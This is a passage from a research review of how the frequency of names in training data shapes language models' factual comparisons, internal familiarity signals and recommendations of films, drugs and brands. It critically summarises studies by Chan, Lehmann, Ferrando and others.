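So a model that only tells household names from almost unknown ones gets a correlation of 0.75. If the average correlation within the groups is *r*, the total becomes 0.75 + 0.25*r*, or about 0.85 for the larger model's pairwise choices. Its actual total is lower because it doesn't separate the groups perfectly. For a normal spread of entities, the correlation is probably lower than the total but higher than the within-group figures, which are too low because each group covers a narrow slice of the ranking.

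The comparison with Wikipedia is also incomplete. To show that the judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow page views, the paper would need to correlate the judgments with both, but its main table has only correlations with exposure. The larger model's judgments have a correlation of 0.795 with exposure, compared with 0.755 for page views. This shows that the judgments are closer to exposure than page views are, but not how close the judgments are to page views.

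The published figures barely restrict the missing one. If the judgments have a correlation of *a* with exposure, and page views have a correlation of *b* with exposure, then the correlation between judgments and page views must lie within

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = 0.795 and *b* = 0.755, the possible range is about 0.2 to 1.0. If the true figure were 0.85, the judgments would follow Wikipedia more closely than they follow exposure. Mozafari and colleagues have released their data, so this should be easy to check.

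The figures do support a weaker claim, that the larger model's pairwise choices must share something with exposure that page views lack. Those choices correlate with exposure more strongly than page views do, both overall and within each group, which could not happen if they were just page views plus unrelated errors. The shared element could be the effect of the counts themselves or real fame that page views miss. The page views begin in July 2015, and someone who was famous in the 1990s may have few readers today but many mentions in older text. Across all the entities, only one of the four sets of model judgments correlates with exposure more strongly than page views do.

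Most importantly, the prompts ask which entity is more popular, so a high correlation may simply mean that the model is accurate. It would be evidence of bias if the same ranking also determined answers to other questions, such as which product is better made.

### Training models on altered text

Chan and colleagues tested for a causal effect by changing how often names appeared in the training data. They trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch on about a billion tokens from the OLMo-2 corpus. Every 200 training steps, they had the models compare countries by area or GDP, or people by year of birth. Models of this size don't learn such comparisons from ordinary text, so the researchers added artificial sentences that stated the right answers.

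To see how a model was choosing at each stage, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts a choice between two options. For entities A and B, it has the form

P(model chooses A) = σ(*b* + *w*₁ log(*n*_A / *n*_B) + *w*₂ log(*v*_A / *v*_B)).

Here *n* is the number of times an entity has appeared in training so far, and *v* is its true value, such as a country's area. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Every pair appears in both orders, so the constant *b* captures a preference for whichever name comes first or last in the question. The researchers removed one of the three terms at a time and measured how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices. They counted the term whose removal worsened the predictions most as the dominant one at that stage.

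The models went through up to three phases. At first they chose the more frequent name, a tendency that peaked around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. Then they chose by position in the question. Some eventually chose by the true values, depending on how much of the text consisted of artificial sentences. At 0.01% or less, the models never got past choosing by position. At 0.1%, the true values began to influence their choices around step 2,500. At 1%, the models went straight from frequency to the true values within the first 1,000 steps. They did about as well on pairs that the researchers had left out of the artificial sentences, so they had not just memorised the answers. The early frequency phase was almost the same in every case.

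Chan and colleagues then selected passages to make the number of mentions per country more equal, and did the same with the artificial sentences. The ratio between the most and least mentioned country fell from 6,800 to 11. The frequency phase almost vanished, and the models learned the right answers sooner. Equalising only the ordinary text also greatly weakened the phase. For birth years, the artificial sentences mattered more, perhaps because ordinary text rarely mentions individual people. In an earlier abstract, Chan and colleagues wrote that the frequency phase disappears under equal counts, but in the full paper they say only that it weakens.

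Part of this result is almost inevitable, because when every country has about 10,000 mentions, no name is much more common than the others and the regression has little variation in frequency to use. The faster learning is more informative, but it has several possible causes. Equal counts give the model more text about countries that were previously rare, which may help it learn their size. The selection also changes the subject matter. Chan and colleagues give the example of replacing passages about United States politics with passages about tropical fruit in Madagascar. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that mention counts affect which name a model chooses, at least early in training.

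### Large models, early and late in training

The same paper tests four OLMo-2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using copies saved at different points in their training. These models learned from natural text alone. The tests cover nine comparisons, including the populations of US states, the box-office takings of films and the endowments of universities. Each comparison has one version asking for the larger entity and one asking for the smaller, making 18 variants.

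When the first public copy of the 32-billion-parameter model was saved, it had seen 9 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of its eventual total. Frequency was then the dominant term in 15 of the 18 variants, including eight of the nine that ask for the smaller entity, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. A model that had begun to learn which countries are large would switch its answer when asked for the smaller one. This model seems to have favoured the common name either way, so salience seems to explain its early behaviour better than a judgment that famous things are bigger.

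Since the frequency phase might have begun before the first public copy, the researchers also repeated the first 1,000 steps of training for the smallest OLMo-2 model. From step 200 onwards, frequency outweighed the true values on seven of the nine comparisons. The true values slightly outweighed frequency on the other two, box-office takings and state population. Chan and colleagues attribute these exceptions to noise because the finished model is poor at both.

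In the position phase, after 84 billion tokens of training, the largest model chose the second person named as the more recently born in 72.5% of pairs, whichever order the names were in. On country areas, true values became dominant after about 400 billion tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model and about a trillion in the 13-billion-parameter one, but never in the two smaller models.

Frequency still appears to have some influence. Even late in training, the small experimental models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name. But a model that ignored frequency could show the same pattern. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more, so when the more frequent country is also the larger, the two probably differ more in size on average, which makes the question easier. A fair test would match the two kinds of pairs on how far apart the true values are.

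Chan and colleagues altered the training text only for the 163-million-parameter models. They observed the same phases in roughly the same order in the large models, but without changing the training text, they say they can't establish that the counts caused the phases there. They also studied only comparisons between two entities with a factual answer. Their results don't cover a model writing a list of the best universities, where the prompt gives no names and no fact settles the order.

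### The same fact from two sides

Mention counts can also affect whether a model accepts the same fact when the two names are swapped. He et al. tested OLMo2-32B on relations that hold equally in both directions, such as marriage, stating each fact in both orders. In one example, a smaller OLMo2 model accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona.

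An entity counted as frequent if it had at least 100,000 mentions in Dolma. The left half of the table below pairs a frequent entity with one that has at most 1,000 mentions. The figures are the shares of true facts that the model accepted.

| Relation | Frequent name first | Rare name first | Both frequent, as recorded | Both frequent, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to | 70.9% | 45.0% | 66.6% | 67.3% |
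| Sibling of | 78.6% | 67.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Twinned with (towns) | 17.6% | 11.0% | 23.1% | 23.2% |
| Borders | 14.7% | 14.1% | 67.4% | 67.6% |

The order of the names made a large difference for marriages and a clear one for siblings and twinned towns, but only when one name was much rarer than the other. For siblings, the gap shrank from 11 points to less than one when the rarer name had between 10,000 and 100,000 mentions. The same preference for starting with the frequent name appeared in a separate set of facts, which Wikidata records with the rare name first, and in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose makers have not disclosed their training text.

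He and colleagues suggest that the cause is how people write. Well-known entities tend to be the subjects of sentences, and subjects usually come first. A model that learns to predict each word from the words before it is therefore trained more often to go from Diego to Raul than from Raul to Diego. This is a conjecture, since they counted how often the names occur but not where in the sentence they appear.

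The model may simply say yes more readily when a question begins with a familiar name. Every fact in the test was true, so this tendency would produce the same figures even if the model knew no more about famous people than about obscure ones. The results for marriages give some support to this explanation. The model accepted 70.9% of marriages between a famous person and an obscure one when the famous name came first, but only about 67% of marriages between two famous people. However, the model may know the first kind of marriage better, because an obscure person may appear in the text mainly as somebody's spouse. Asking about false marriages as well would distinguish between the two explanations.

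If the gap does reflect knowledge, frequency could also influence judgments in a less obvious way. A model may know a fact about an obscure person but fail to use it when the question starts from that person. When asked about two scholars in turn, the model could then use more of what it knows about the famous one, even if it had learned the same number of facts about both.

### From familiar to preferred

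So far, the evidence links how often a name appears in the training data to a model's knowledge of it, estimates of its popularity, and the choice of that name in a factual question. There is much less evidence that frequency makes a model rate something more favorably. In people, the tendency to like things simply because they are familiar is called the mere-exposure effect.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for a bias toward common words in reward models, which score a language model's replies during its later training. They asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. Common English words scored higher in eight of the ten models, and in all ten when the question asked for the "best" thing instead.

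But positive words are more common in English than negative ones, so the researchers repeated the analysis while controlling for how positive each word is. Common words then still scored higher in only two of the ten models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for the "worst" thing ever. A model that liked common things should not also rate them as better examples of the worst thing, so the pattern fits a preference for common words as answers more than a high opinion of what they stand for. The study tested words in general, not names of people or companies specifically.

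Repetition within a prompt gives mixed results too. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which simulates social media, Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated content about one point truer than unseen content, and its ratings of importance rose even more. Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings rose by only 0.1, and GPT-5-nano's did not change significantly. Repeating content in a prompt is also very different from repeating it a huge number of times in training data.

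For brands, direct evidence shows that the preferred name can differ from the best-known one. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of brand. The models usually answered Nike when asked to name a brand of running shoe, but usually chose Brooks when asked to recommend some and then pick one. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. The picks were often not the market leader, but they were not obscure, and included Apple laptops and Sony cameras.

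Parikh traced this change through the training of three open models, including the OLMo 3 family that Mozafari and colleagues tested. After pretraining, the models already associated the recommended brands with advice to some extent. One model, for example, tended to complete a sentence recommending a good web browser with Firefox, and a sentence describing a well-known browser with Chrome. The biggest change came later, during direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In this stage, the models' probability of picking the recommended brand over the best-known one from a short list rose by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points. However, the brands OLMo 3 7B picked in its written answers changed only in a later stage.

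This stage also tended to favour brands that the model had found less obvious after pretraining. The correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.23, but negative in all three models. The models probably didn't learn these choices directly from the training examples. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used to train OLMo 3 for brand recommendations, and found the model's eventual pick in only three of the preferred answers and one of the rejected ones. Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the other models that judged which answers were better. GPT-4o was the judge for the third model, Tulu 3, and the training moved Tulu 3's picks towards GPT-4o's favourites by about 8 percentage points.

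## Why can a famous name win when the model knows the right answer?

Unlike brand recommendations, comparisons of heights or populations have right answers. They show that a language model can pick the wrong name even when it can state the facts that would give the right one. Fame is one cause of these errors, though not the biggest, and letting the model reason before it answers seems to remove much of fame's effect. Researchers have also found several signals inside models that mark a name as familiar, but they have mostly tested whether these signals make a model more or less likely to answer, not whether they affect which of two names it picks.

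### Numbers that the models do not use

The main evidence comes from a study by Lehmann and colleagues, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference EACL 2026. They tested ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on ten numerical attributes, including river length, stadium capacity and the hotness of chilli peppers. They asked about each pair of entities in twelve ways, using three wordings that asked for the larger entity and three that asked for the smaller, each with the names in both orders. Separately, they asked for each entity's value in three wordings and kept the answer in which the model was most confident.

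Suppose a model puts the Bega River at 250 km and the Mystic River at 110 km, which are both about right, but picks the Mystic when asked which is longer. The study has three measures, and this pair counts differently in each:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct choices that are right. The model's choice of the Mystic is an error.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model's own numbers give the right order. Here they do.
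- Internal consistency is the share of direct choices that agree with the model's own numbers. Here they disagree.

The models' numerical answers were consistently much more accurate than their pairwise choices, and the smallest models chose barely better than guessing. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but still made worse choices, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their errors.

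The method probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers' software kept the one closest to the truth, mainly to avoid mistaking a year for a population. The researchers also kept only the most confident of the three numerical answers, but scored all twelve direct choices separately. A majority vote over the twelve would have cancelled out some of the errors caused by the wording or the order of the names.

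### How much does fame matter?

Lehmann and colleagues then measured how strongly four clues affected the direct choices: which entity is more popular, which comes first in the question, which has a name more closely associated with words such as "longest", and which is larger according to the model's own numbers. In ordinary data these clues overlap. Mount Everest, for example, is famous, and its name often appears near "tallest".

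To separate the four clues, the researchers selected a subset of questions with equal numbers of each of the 16 possible combinations of right and wrong clues. Each clue is therefore right in half of the questions, and whether it is right is unrelated to whether the others are.

They measured the effect of each clue by its risk ratio,

RR = P(right answer | clue is right) / P(right answer | clue is wrong).

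Suppose a model gets 690 of 1,000 questions right when the more popular entity is the correct answer, and 600 of 1,000 when it is not. The risk ratio for popularity is 0.69 / 0.60 = 1.15. A ratio of 1 would mean that popularity had no effect.

| Clue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of the names | Almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, and the strongest of the three surface clues in every model |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
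| Association with words like "longest" | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | Around 1.5 in the largest models |

These ratios are easier to interpret as percentage points. If a model gets a share *A* of the balanced questions right, its accuracy differs between the two halves by

2*A*(RR − 1) / (RR + 1).

At an overall accuracy of 60%, risk ratios of 1.1 and 1.25 mean differences of about 6 and 13 percentage points. A model would show the same differences if it went purely by fame in 6% to 13% of cases and ignored it in the rest.

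The ratio of 1.5 for the model's own numbers is lower than it may seem. A model that always followed its numbers would be right exactly when they were right, and the ratio would be infinite. At 60% accuracy, a ratio of 1.5 means the model is right 72% of the time when its numbers are right and 48% of the time when they are wrong. Noise may explain some of the shortfall, because the models' numbers vary with the wording of the question.

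Risk ratios are also a poor way to compare models. A gain of ten percentage points gives a ratio of 1.2 for a model that starts at 50%, but 1.125 for one that starts at 80%. So a lower ratio in a better model doesn't show that fame affects it less.

As in the tests by Chan and colleagues, the questions may also be easier when the famous entity is the larger one, and balancing on the model's own numbers removes only part of this difference. Lehmann and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain each result. A fairly weak factor would be enough to explain the popularity result, with a risk ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.6 for its links to both the clue and the right answer. Explaining the effect of name order in Qwen3-1.7B would require a risk ratio of 3.28. The evidence for an effect of order is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an effect of fame.

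### Predicting choices from surface clues

The researchers also tried to predict each model's choices without using its knowledge. They fitted a logistic regression that used only which entity was more popular, which name was more closely associated with words for large things, and any general preference for the name listed first or last. The regression predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. For the larger models, the numbers predicted the choices better, though the regression still came close.

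This comparison favours the formula, because the researchers fitted it to each model's choices but did not adjust the numbers. If a model picks the first name 70% of the time, a formula that always predicts the first name is right 70% of the time without using fame at all. The result shows that small models often don't use what they know, but it doesn't show that they go by fame instead.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at choosing when to rely on their knowledge. They looked at cases where a model's numbers favored one answer and the surface clues favored another. In the largest models, the two numbers were about 0.79 standard deviations further apart when the model followed its numbers than when it followed the clues. In the smallest models, the difference was 0.04. The larger models also tended to fall back on surface clues when their numbers were inaccurate.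 But a model could show the first pattern without choosing between strategies. If it always compared its numbers, with some random error, it would still follow them more often when they were far apart.

### What reasoning changes

Three of the models, all from the Qwen3 family, can write out their reasoning before they answer. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, their pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points and their internal consistency by about as much. The effects of popularity, order and word association became negligible in the versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but the effects of popularity and word association hardly changed in the smallest version.

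A likely reason is that a model answering directly has to recall two numbers and compare them before it writes anything. If it writes the numbers down first, it can refer back to them. But in many of the examples of written reasoning the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer before it had recalled any numbers.

Reasoning can also change a model's estimates. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686, which is the wrong order. In its reasoning, it put them at about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis as the lower. Mount Davis is actually 979 metres high, so the model still overestimated it by about 50%.

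These models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and tests of stronger ones give only indirect evidence. On PopMCQ, famous wrong options appeared to lower the accuracy of three commercial models, including the reasoning model o1-mini, although the published figures contain inconsistencies. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a model's choice between two options depended on their order. The rate was 30% for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. Size alone therefore doesn't remove the effect of order, but the study didn't test fame or compare models with and without reasoning.

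Reasoning may also help less with recommendations. A model can recall the heights of two mountains and compare them, but no single number determines which headphones are best, and counting each brand's merits can favour the better-documented one.

### Internal signals of a familiar name

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, which the model's layers update one after another. Researchers look for directions in these vectors, patterns of numbers that become stronger when the text has a certain property. One tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each vector into a few patterns, called features, out of many thousands. To test what a feature does, researchers can add more of it to the vector while the model runs, which is called steering.

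In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active almost only on known entities and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. The known-entity feature responded to Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature to "Michael Joordan" and a film called "20 Angry Men".

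Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline to answer almost every question about unknown entities, and could even make it decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Turning up the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a similar result for Anthropic's Claude, which by default declines to answer questions about unfamiliar names. Signals of a known entity override this default, sometimes wrongly.

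Ferrando and colleagues also found that the features affected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Some heads retrieve facts about an entity, and these attended less to the entity's name when the researchers amplified the unknown-entity feature and more when they amplified the known-entity feature. When a model compares a famous option with an obscure one, this effect could lead it to retrieve more about the famous one, but the experiments used questions about one entity at a time.

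These features track whether a model can recall facts, which is related to fame but not the same. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested popularity more directly, using 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities and 240 invented names. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to tell real names from invented ones. In models with extra training on Polish, the classifier's score also rose with Wikipedia page views (average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was never above 0.11.

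The classifier learned from the most popular real names, which could produce some correlation with page views. But Brzezinka used the same method for every model, so this doesn't easily explain the difference between them. One model was available before and after further training on Polish text, and its correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28. This suggests that training on text about these people and places made the signal more sensitive to their popularity.

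### Does the model use these signals?

Steering can push a feature far beyond its normal range, so an effect doesn't prove that the model ordinarily relies on it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with the features that Ferrando and colleagues found. They first confirmed that strong steering works, then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its normal range.

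| Change to the unknown-entity feature | Change in how often Gemma 2 gave no real answer |
|---|---|
| Strong steering from the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 points |
| The same extreme value, at the name only | +12.0 points |
| A high but normal value, at the name only | +1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2) |

At normal values, this feature therefore has little effect on whether the model answers. Other signals of familiarity may matter more. Che and Li also computed a broader direction from the average difference between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one produced 89% of the usual difference in how often the model gave no answer. Copying the value the other way removed only 7% of the difference. This signal can be enough to stop the model from answering, but the model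 seems to have other ways to detect unfamiliar names.

Another of their experiments kept the entity the same and changed only how familiar its name was. The game Battlefield Play4Free, for example, also goes by the rare abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, Gemma 2 was 11.2 points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying the model's whole internal vector for the common name into the question with the rare name recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

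This is good causal evidence that a familiar name helps a model retrieve information it has stored. It doesn't show that a general familiarity signal is responsible, because the copied vector also contains information about which game the question refers to.

Results from other models are mixed. Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B along a direction for familiarity and raised its refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way lowered its refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%. But Brzezinka tested only 42 athletes in each group and changed the model's vectors throughout its answer, so the results don't show that the model normally uses this direction to decide whether to answer.

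Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a direction in a small Gemma 2 model that perfectly separated questions about real entities from questions about invented ones. When they used it to try to make the model more cautious, the model refused less often and made up more answers. A direction that lets researchers detect familiarity therefore does not always let them control the model's behaviour.

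### Larger vectors for frequent names

Names that appear often in training may also have vectors with a larger norm, or length. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors of names in questions that Llama-3-8B got right and wrong. When the model's wrong answer had little to do with the person or thing in question, the name's vector was about 5% shorter in the middle layers than when the model answered correctly. Cheang and colleagues suggest this is because those names were rarer in training. They cite earlier work that links frequency to vector length, but they used Wikipedia page views instead of counting mentions.

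The length of a name's input vector may also carry some information. In the test by Galeone and colleagues, it was enough to tell real from invented entities with 83% accuracy. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a related pattern in how models store facts. For some types of fact, a simple linear formula can recover the answer from the name's vector. The formula works better for terms that appear often in the training data, and the link is strong enough to estimate roughly how often a term appeared.

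These findings are all correlations, and a longer vector doesn't automatically give a name more influence on the answer, because most current models rescale their vectors before each step of processing.

### Errors that look like facts

Cheang and colleagues found that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether its answer is true. These states may therefore be of little help in detecting and correcting errors caused by a famous name. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. The same association gives the right answer when the question is where Obama studied. By contrast, if a model says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it is probably guessing.

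To distinguish these two kinds of error, the researchers stopped the model from using the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated with the subject if the predictions changed more than they did on average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

They then trained classifiers to separate correct answers from errors using Llama-3-8B's internal states. The best one scored 0.93 at separating correct answers from unassociated errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.69 for associated errors. Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. It refused in 82% of new cases of unassociated error, but in only 33% of new cases of associated error.

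Associated errors are much more common for popular subjects:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Even in the most popular group, though, only 14 of every 48 errors (about 29%) are associated errors, so most errors about well-known subjects are still the kind that is easier to detect. Associated errors also resemble facts partly because they are defined as errors that depend heavily on the subject's name. But the two remained similar when the researchers disrupted other parts of the model's processing, which the definition doesn't involve.

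None of these experiments changed a familiarity signal and then asked a model to choose between two entities. The closest tests used recommender systems, which learn from records of people's choices rather than from text. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) identifies a direction for popularity inside such systems and uses it to make their recommendations more or less popular. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) does something similar with features from a sparse autoencoder.

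A similar test on language models could use the balanced pairs from Lehmann and colleagues. Researchers would give the obscure name the famous name's familiarity signal, at a normal strength, and see whether the model chose the obscure name more often. They would first need to find such a signal. Chan and colleagues list as an open question whether models have an internal representation that tracks how often a name appears.

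## Do models recommend well-known products and brands too often?

Recommender systems favoured popular items long before people used language models for recommendations. Shops and streaming services train these systems on records of what people clicked on, watched or bought. One common method, collaborative filtering, finds users with similar histories and recommends what they chose. Popular items appear in far more histories, so the method tends to give them more weight. Its recommendations then bring those items more clicks, which become training data for the next version.

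A language model learns mainly from text, so it is largely outside this loop. But people write more about famous films and brands, so the model could acquire the same bias from the text.

### An early result on films

Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, compared the two kinds of system on MovieLens 10M, a public collection of 10 million film ratings. They gave four language models part of a user's viewing history and asked each for ten films the user hadn't seen.

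Under their definition, recommending blockbusters to someone who mostly watches blockbusters is not a bias. A system is biased only if its recommendations are more popular than that user's usual choices. If φ(*a*) is the number of ratings that film *a* has received, their measure is

log popularity difference = (average of log φ over the recommended films) − (average of log φ over the films the user watched).

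A score of zero means the recommendations are as popular as the user's usual films. The logarithm stops a few blockbusters from dominating the averages. GPT-4 scored 0.392, and *e* to the power of 0.392 is about 1.5, so its recommendations typically had about 1.5 times as many ratings as the films in the user's history.

| System | Log popularity difference | Popularity compared with the user's usual films | Hit rate, top ten |
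|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 1.5 times | 5.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 1.5 times | 8.1% |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 times | 5.7% |
| Collaborative filter, similar users | 0.63 | 1.9 times | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 times | 6.7% |
| Collaborative filter, similar films | 0.96 | 2.6 times | 28.2% |
| Always the most popular films | 1.46 | 4.3 times | 1.4% |

All four language models recommended films that were too popular for the user, but three did so less than either collaborative filter. Lichtenberg and his co-authors found this surprising, since famous films probably dominate the training text.

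The last column weakens the result. It measures how often the top ten included films that the researchers had held back from the user's history, and the language models did far worse than the collaborative filters, which could learn from other users' ratings. A system could get a popularity score of zero without any information about the user's taste beyond how popular their usual films are, by choosing at random from films of about the same popularity.

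When the researchers changed the prompt to ask GPT-4 to match the popularity of the user's past films, its score fell only from 0.39 to 0.34. When they asked for niche films, the score fell to −0.97, far below the user's usual level, and the hit rate dropped to 0.5%. Some of those niche films may have been good suggestions that were missing from the MovieLens catalogue.

### Books, music and films since then

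In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026), Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three datasets. The table gives the average number of users in the data who had interacted with each recommended item.

| System | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most popular | 138 | 348 | 182 |
| Most accurate collaborative filter | 44 | 153 | 100 |
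| GPT-4 | 40 | 102 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 99 | 91 |
| Matching items by genre (and author, for books) | 7 | 88 | 24 |
| Random | 6 | 32 | 22 |

GPT-4 again recommended less popular items than the best collaborative filter, though only slightly for books and films. For books, it was also about twice as accurate as any conventional system, so it didn't sacrifice accuracy by recommending less popular ones. For music and films, it was less accurate than the best filter. Di Palma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 recommends less popular items than GPT-3.5, but their figures support this only for books.

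The order changed for film users with no more than ten recorded ratings. GPT-4's recommendations to them averaged 103 interactions, compared with 65 for the collaborative filter, and were also more accurate. When a system has so little data about someone, a popular film may be the better guess.

These models are old and may have seen the test data. Di Palma and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of a related MovieLens dataset. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the bias of language models as weaker than that of traditional recommenders, but reports that fine-tuning amplifies it. A likely reason, given in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025), is that a model trained further on recommendation data may absorb the popularity patterns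 in that data. A company that fine-tunes a language model on its own click records may therefore recreate the feedback loop in which popular products are recommended more, get more clicks, and are then recommended even more.

*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) concludes that popularity bias persists in language models, based on how their errors divide between popular and unpopular items. However, models could also make more errors on unpopular items because they know less about them, which is a different problem from popularity bias.

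### Drugs with the same active ingredient

It is hard to say which film a model should have recommended, because films differ in quality and people differ in taste. Medicines with the same active ingredient are much closer to interchangeable. *Large Language Models Show Product Name Convergence in Drug Recommendations*, led by senior author Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University, appeared in *Nature Health* in October 2026. According to Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, the researchers wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient cases covering 123 combinations of disease and drug, and varied the patients' demographic and economic circumstances. Each case named the disease and the active ingredient, so the model only had to choose a product.

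The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and MedGemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4. Together the models gave about 880,000 answers, each naming three products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each ingredient had an average of 5.5 approved products, but on average a single product received 97.5% of the first choices. The models tended to prefer the original brand to generic copies, according to JST's *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a statement from the Japanese agency that funded the work.

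The 97.5% figure shows only that the models were consistent, and a model that always picked the cheapest generic would be just as consistent. The evidence that they favoured famous products is that they mostly picked brand-name drugs that ranked high in Google searches and had their own Wikipedia pages. Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, adds that the models tended to pass over recently approved products and the ones doctors prescribe most, and that some of their suggestions were no longer on sale. The discontinued suggestions fit an effect of training data particularly well, because a drug can remain prominent in old text after it is withdrawn.

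It also suggests that the models were recalling product names instead of choosing from a list of what was available. If so, some of the result reflects how easily brand names come to mind. Generic products often have no name of their own besides the ingredient's, so a model asked to name a product may give the brand. Journalists also favor brand names. *Analysis of the use of trade names versus active ingredient names* counted 470 mentions of "Aspirin" in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* between 2014 and 2023, and 45 of acetylsalicylic acid. It is less likely that the models didn't know the generics, since *When helpfulness backfires* reports that five older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, could match brand and generic names almost perfectly. A follow-up could give the models a full list of products with prices, which would remove the need for recall.

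The study also compared the models' choices with real prescriptions. The two agreed in only 29.7% of answers, according to 24 Канал's *Чат-боти радять найдорожчі бренди ліків замість дешевих аналогів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. How low that is depends on what counts as agreement. Suppose five products have 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% of prescriptions, and a model recommends them in exactly those proportions. The chance that its choice matches a randomly selected real prescription is the sum of the squared shares,

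0.5² + 0.2² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.32.

A model that recommended each product exactly in proportion to its market share would agree with individual prescriptions only 32% of the time. If agreement instead means choosing the most prescribed product, the same model would agree 50% of the time, which makes the 29.7% agreement rate look worse.

Price is the clearer problem. 24 Канал reports that, compared with doctors' prescriptions, the models chose the most expensive options in 74.5% of cases. In a simulation that replaced the real mix of products with the models' choices, yearly costs to pharmacies rose by $55.6 million, which Wanjek describes as roughly eleven times the original total. The original total was therefore about $5 million to $6 million, a tiny part of American drug spending, so the ratio is more informative than the dollar increase. American pharmacists can often substitute a generic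 for a prescribed brand, which would probably reduce the effect in practice.

When told to prioritise cheaper or generic products, the models chose them more often, but their choices were still concentrated on a few products. This is good evidence of a preference that harms patients who pay for their medicine and would get the same medicine whether they bought the original brand or a generic. It is weaker evidence that fame causes the preference, because the original brands are usually also the most searched for and written about. Comparing famous and obscure generics would help to separate the effect of fame from the effect of being the original brand.

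### Changing only the brand name

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave the models every product's name and specifications, so the models did not have to recall products from memory. Each list contained ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same ingredients and price, a 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, in English and Chinese.

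Chu and Hou call this a complete monopoly, since an even split would give each product 10% of the recommendations. But a company's known record is a reasonable way to choose between otherwise equal products, and even a judge who gave fame very little weight would pick CeraVe every time.
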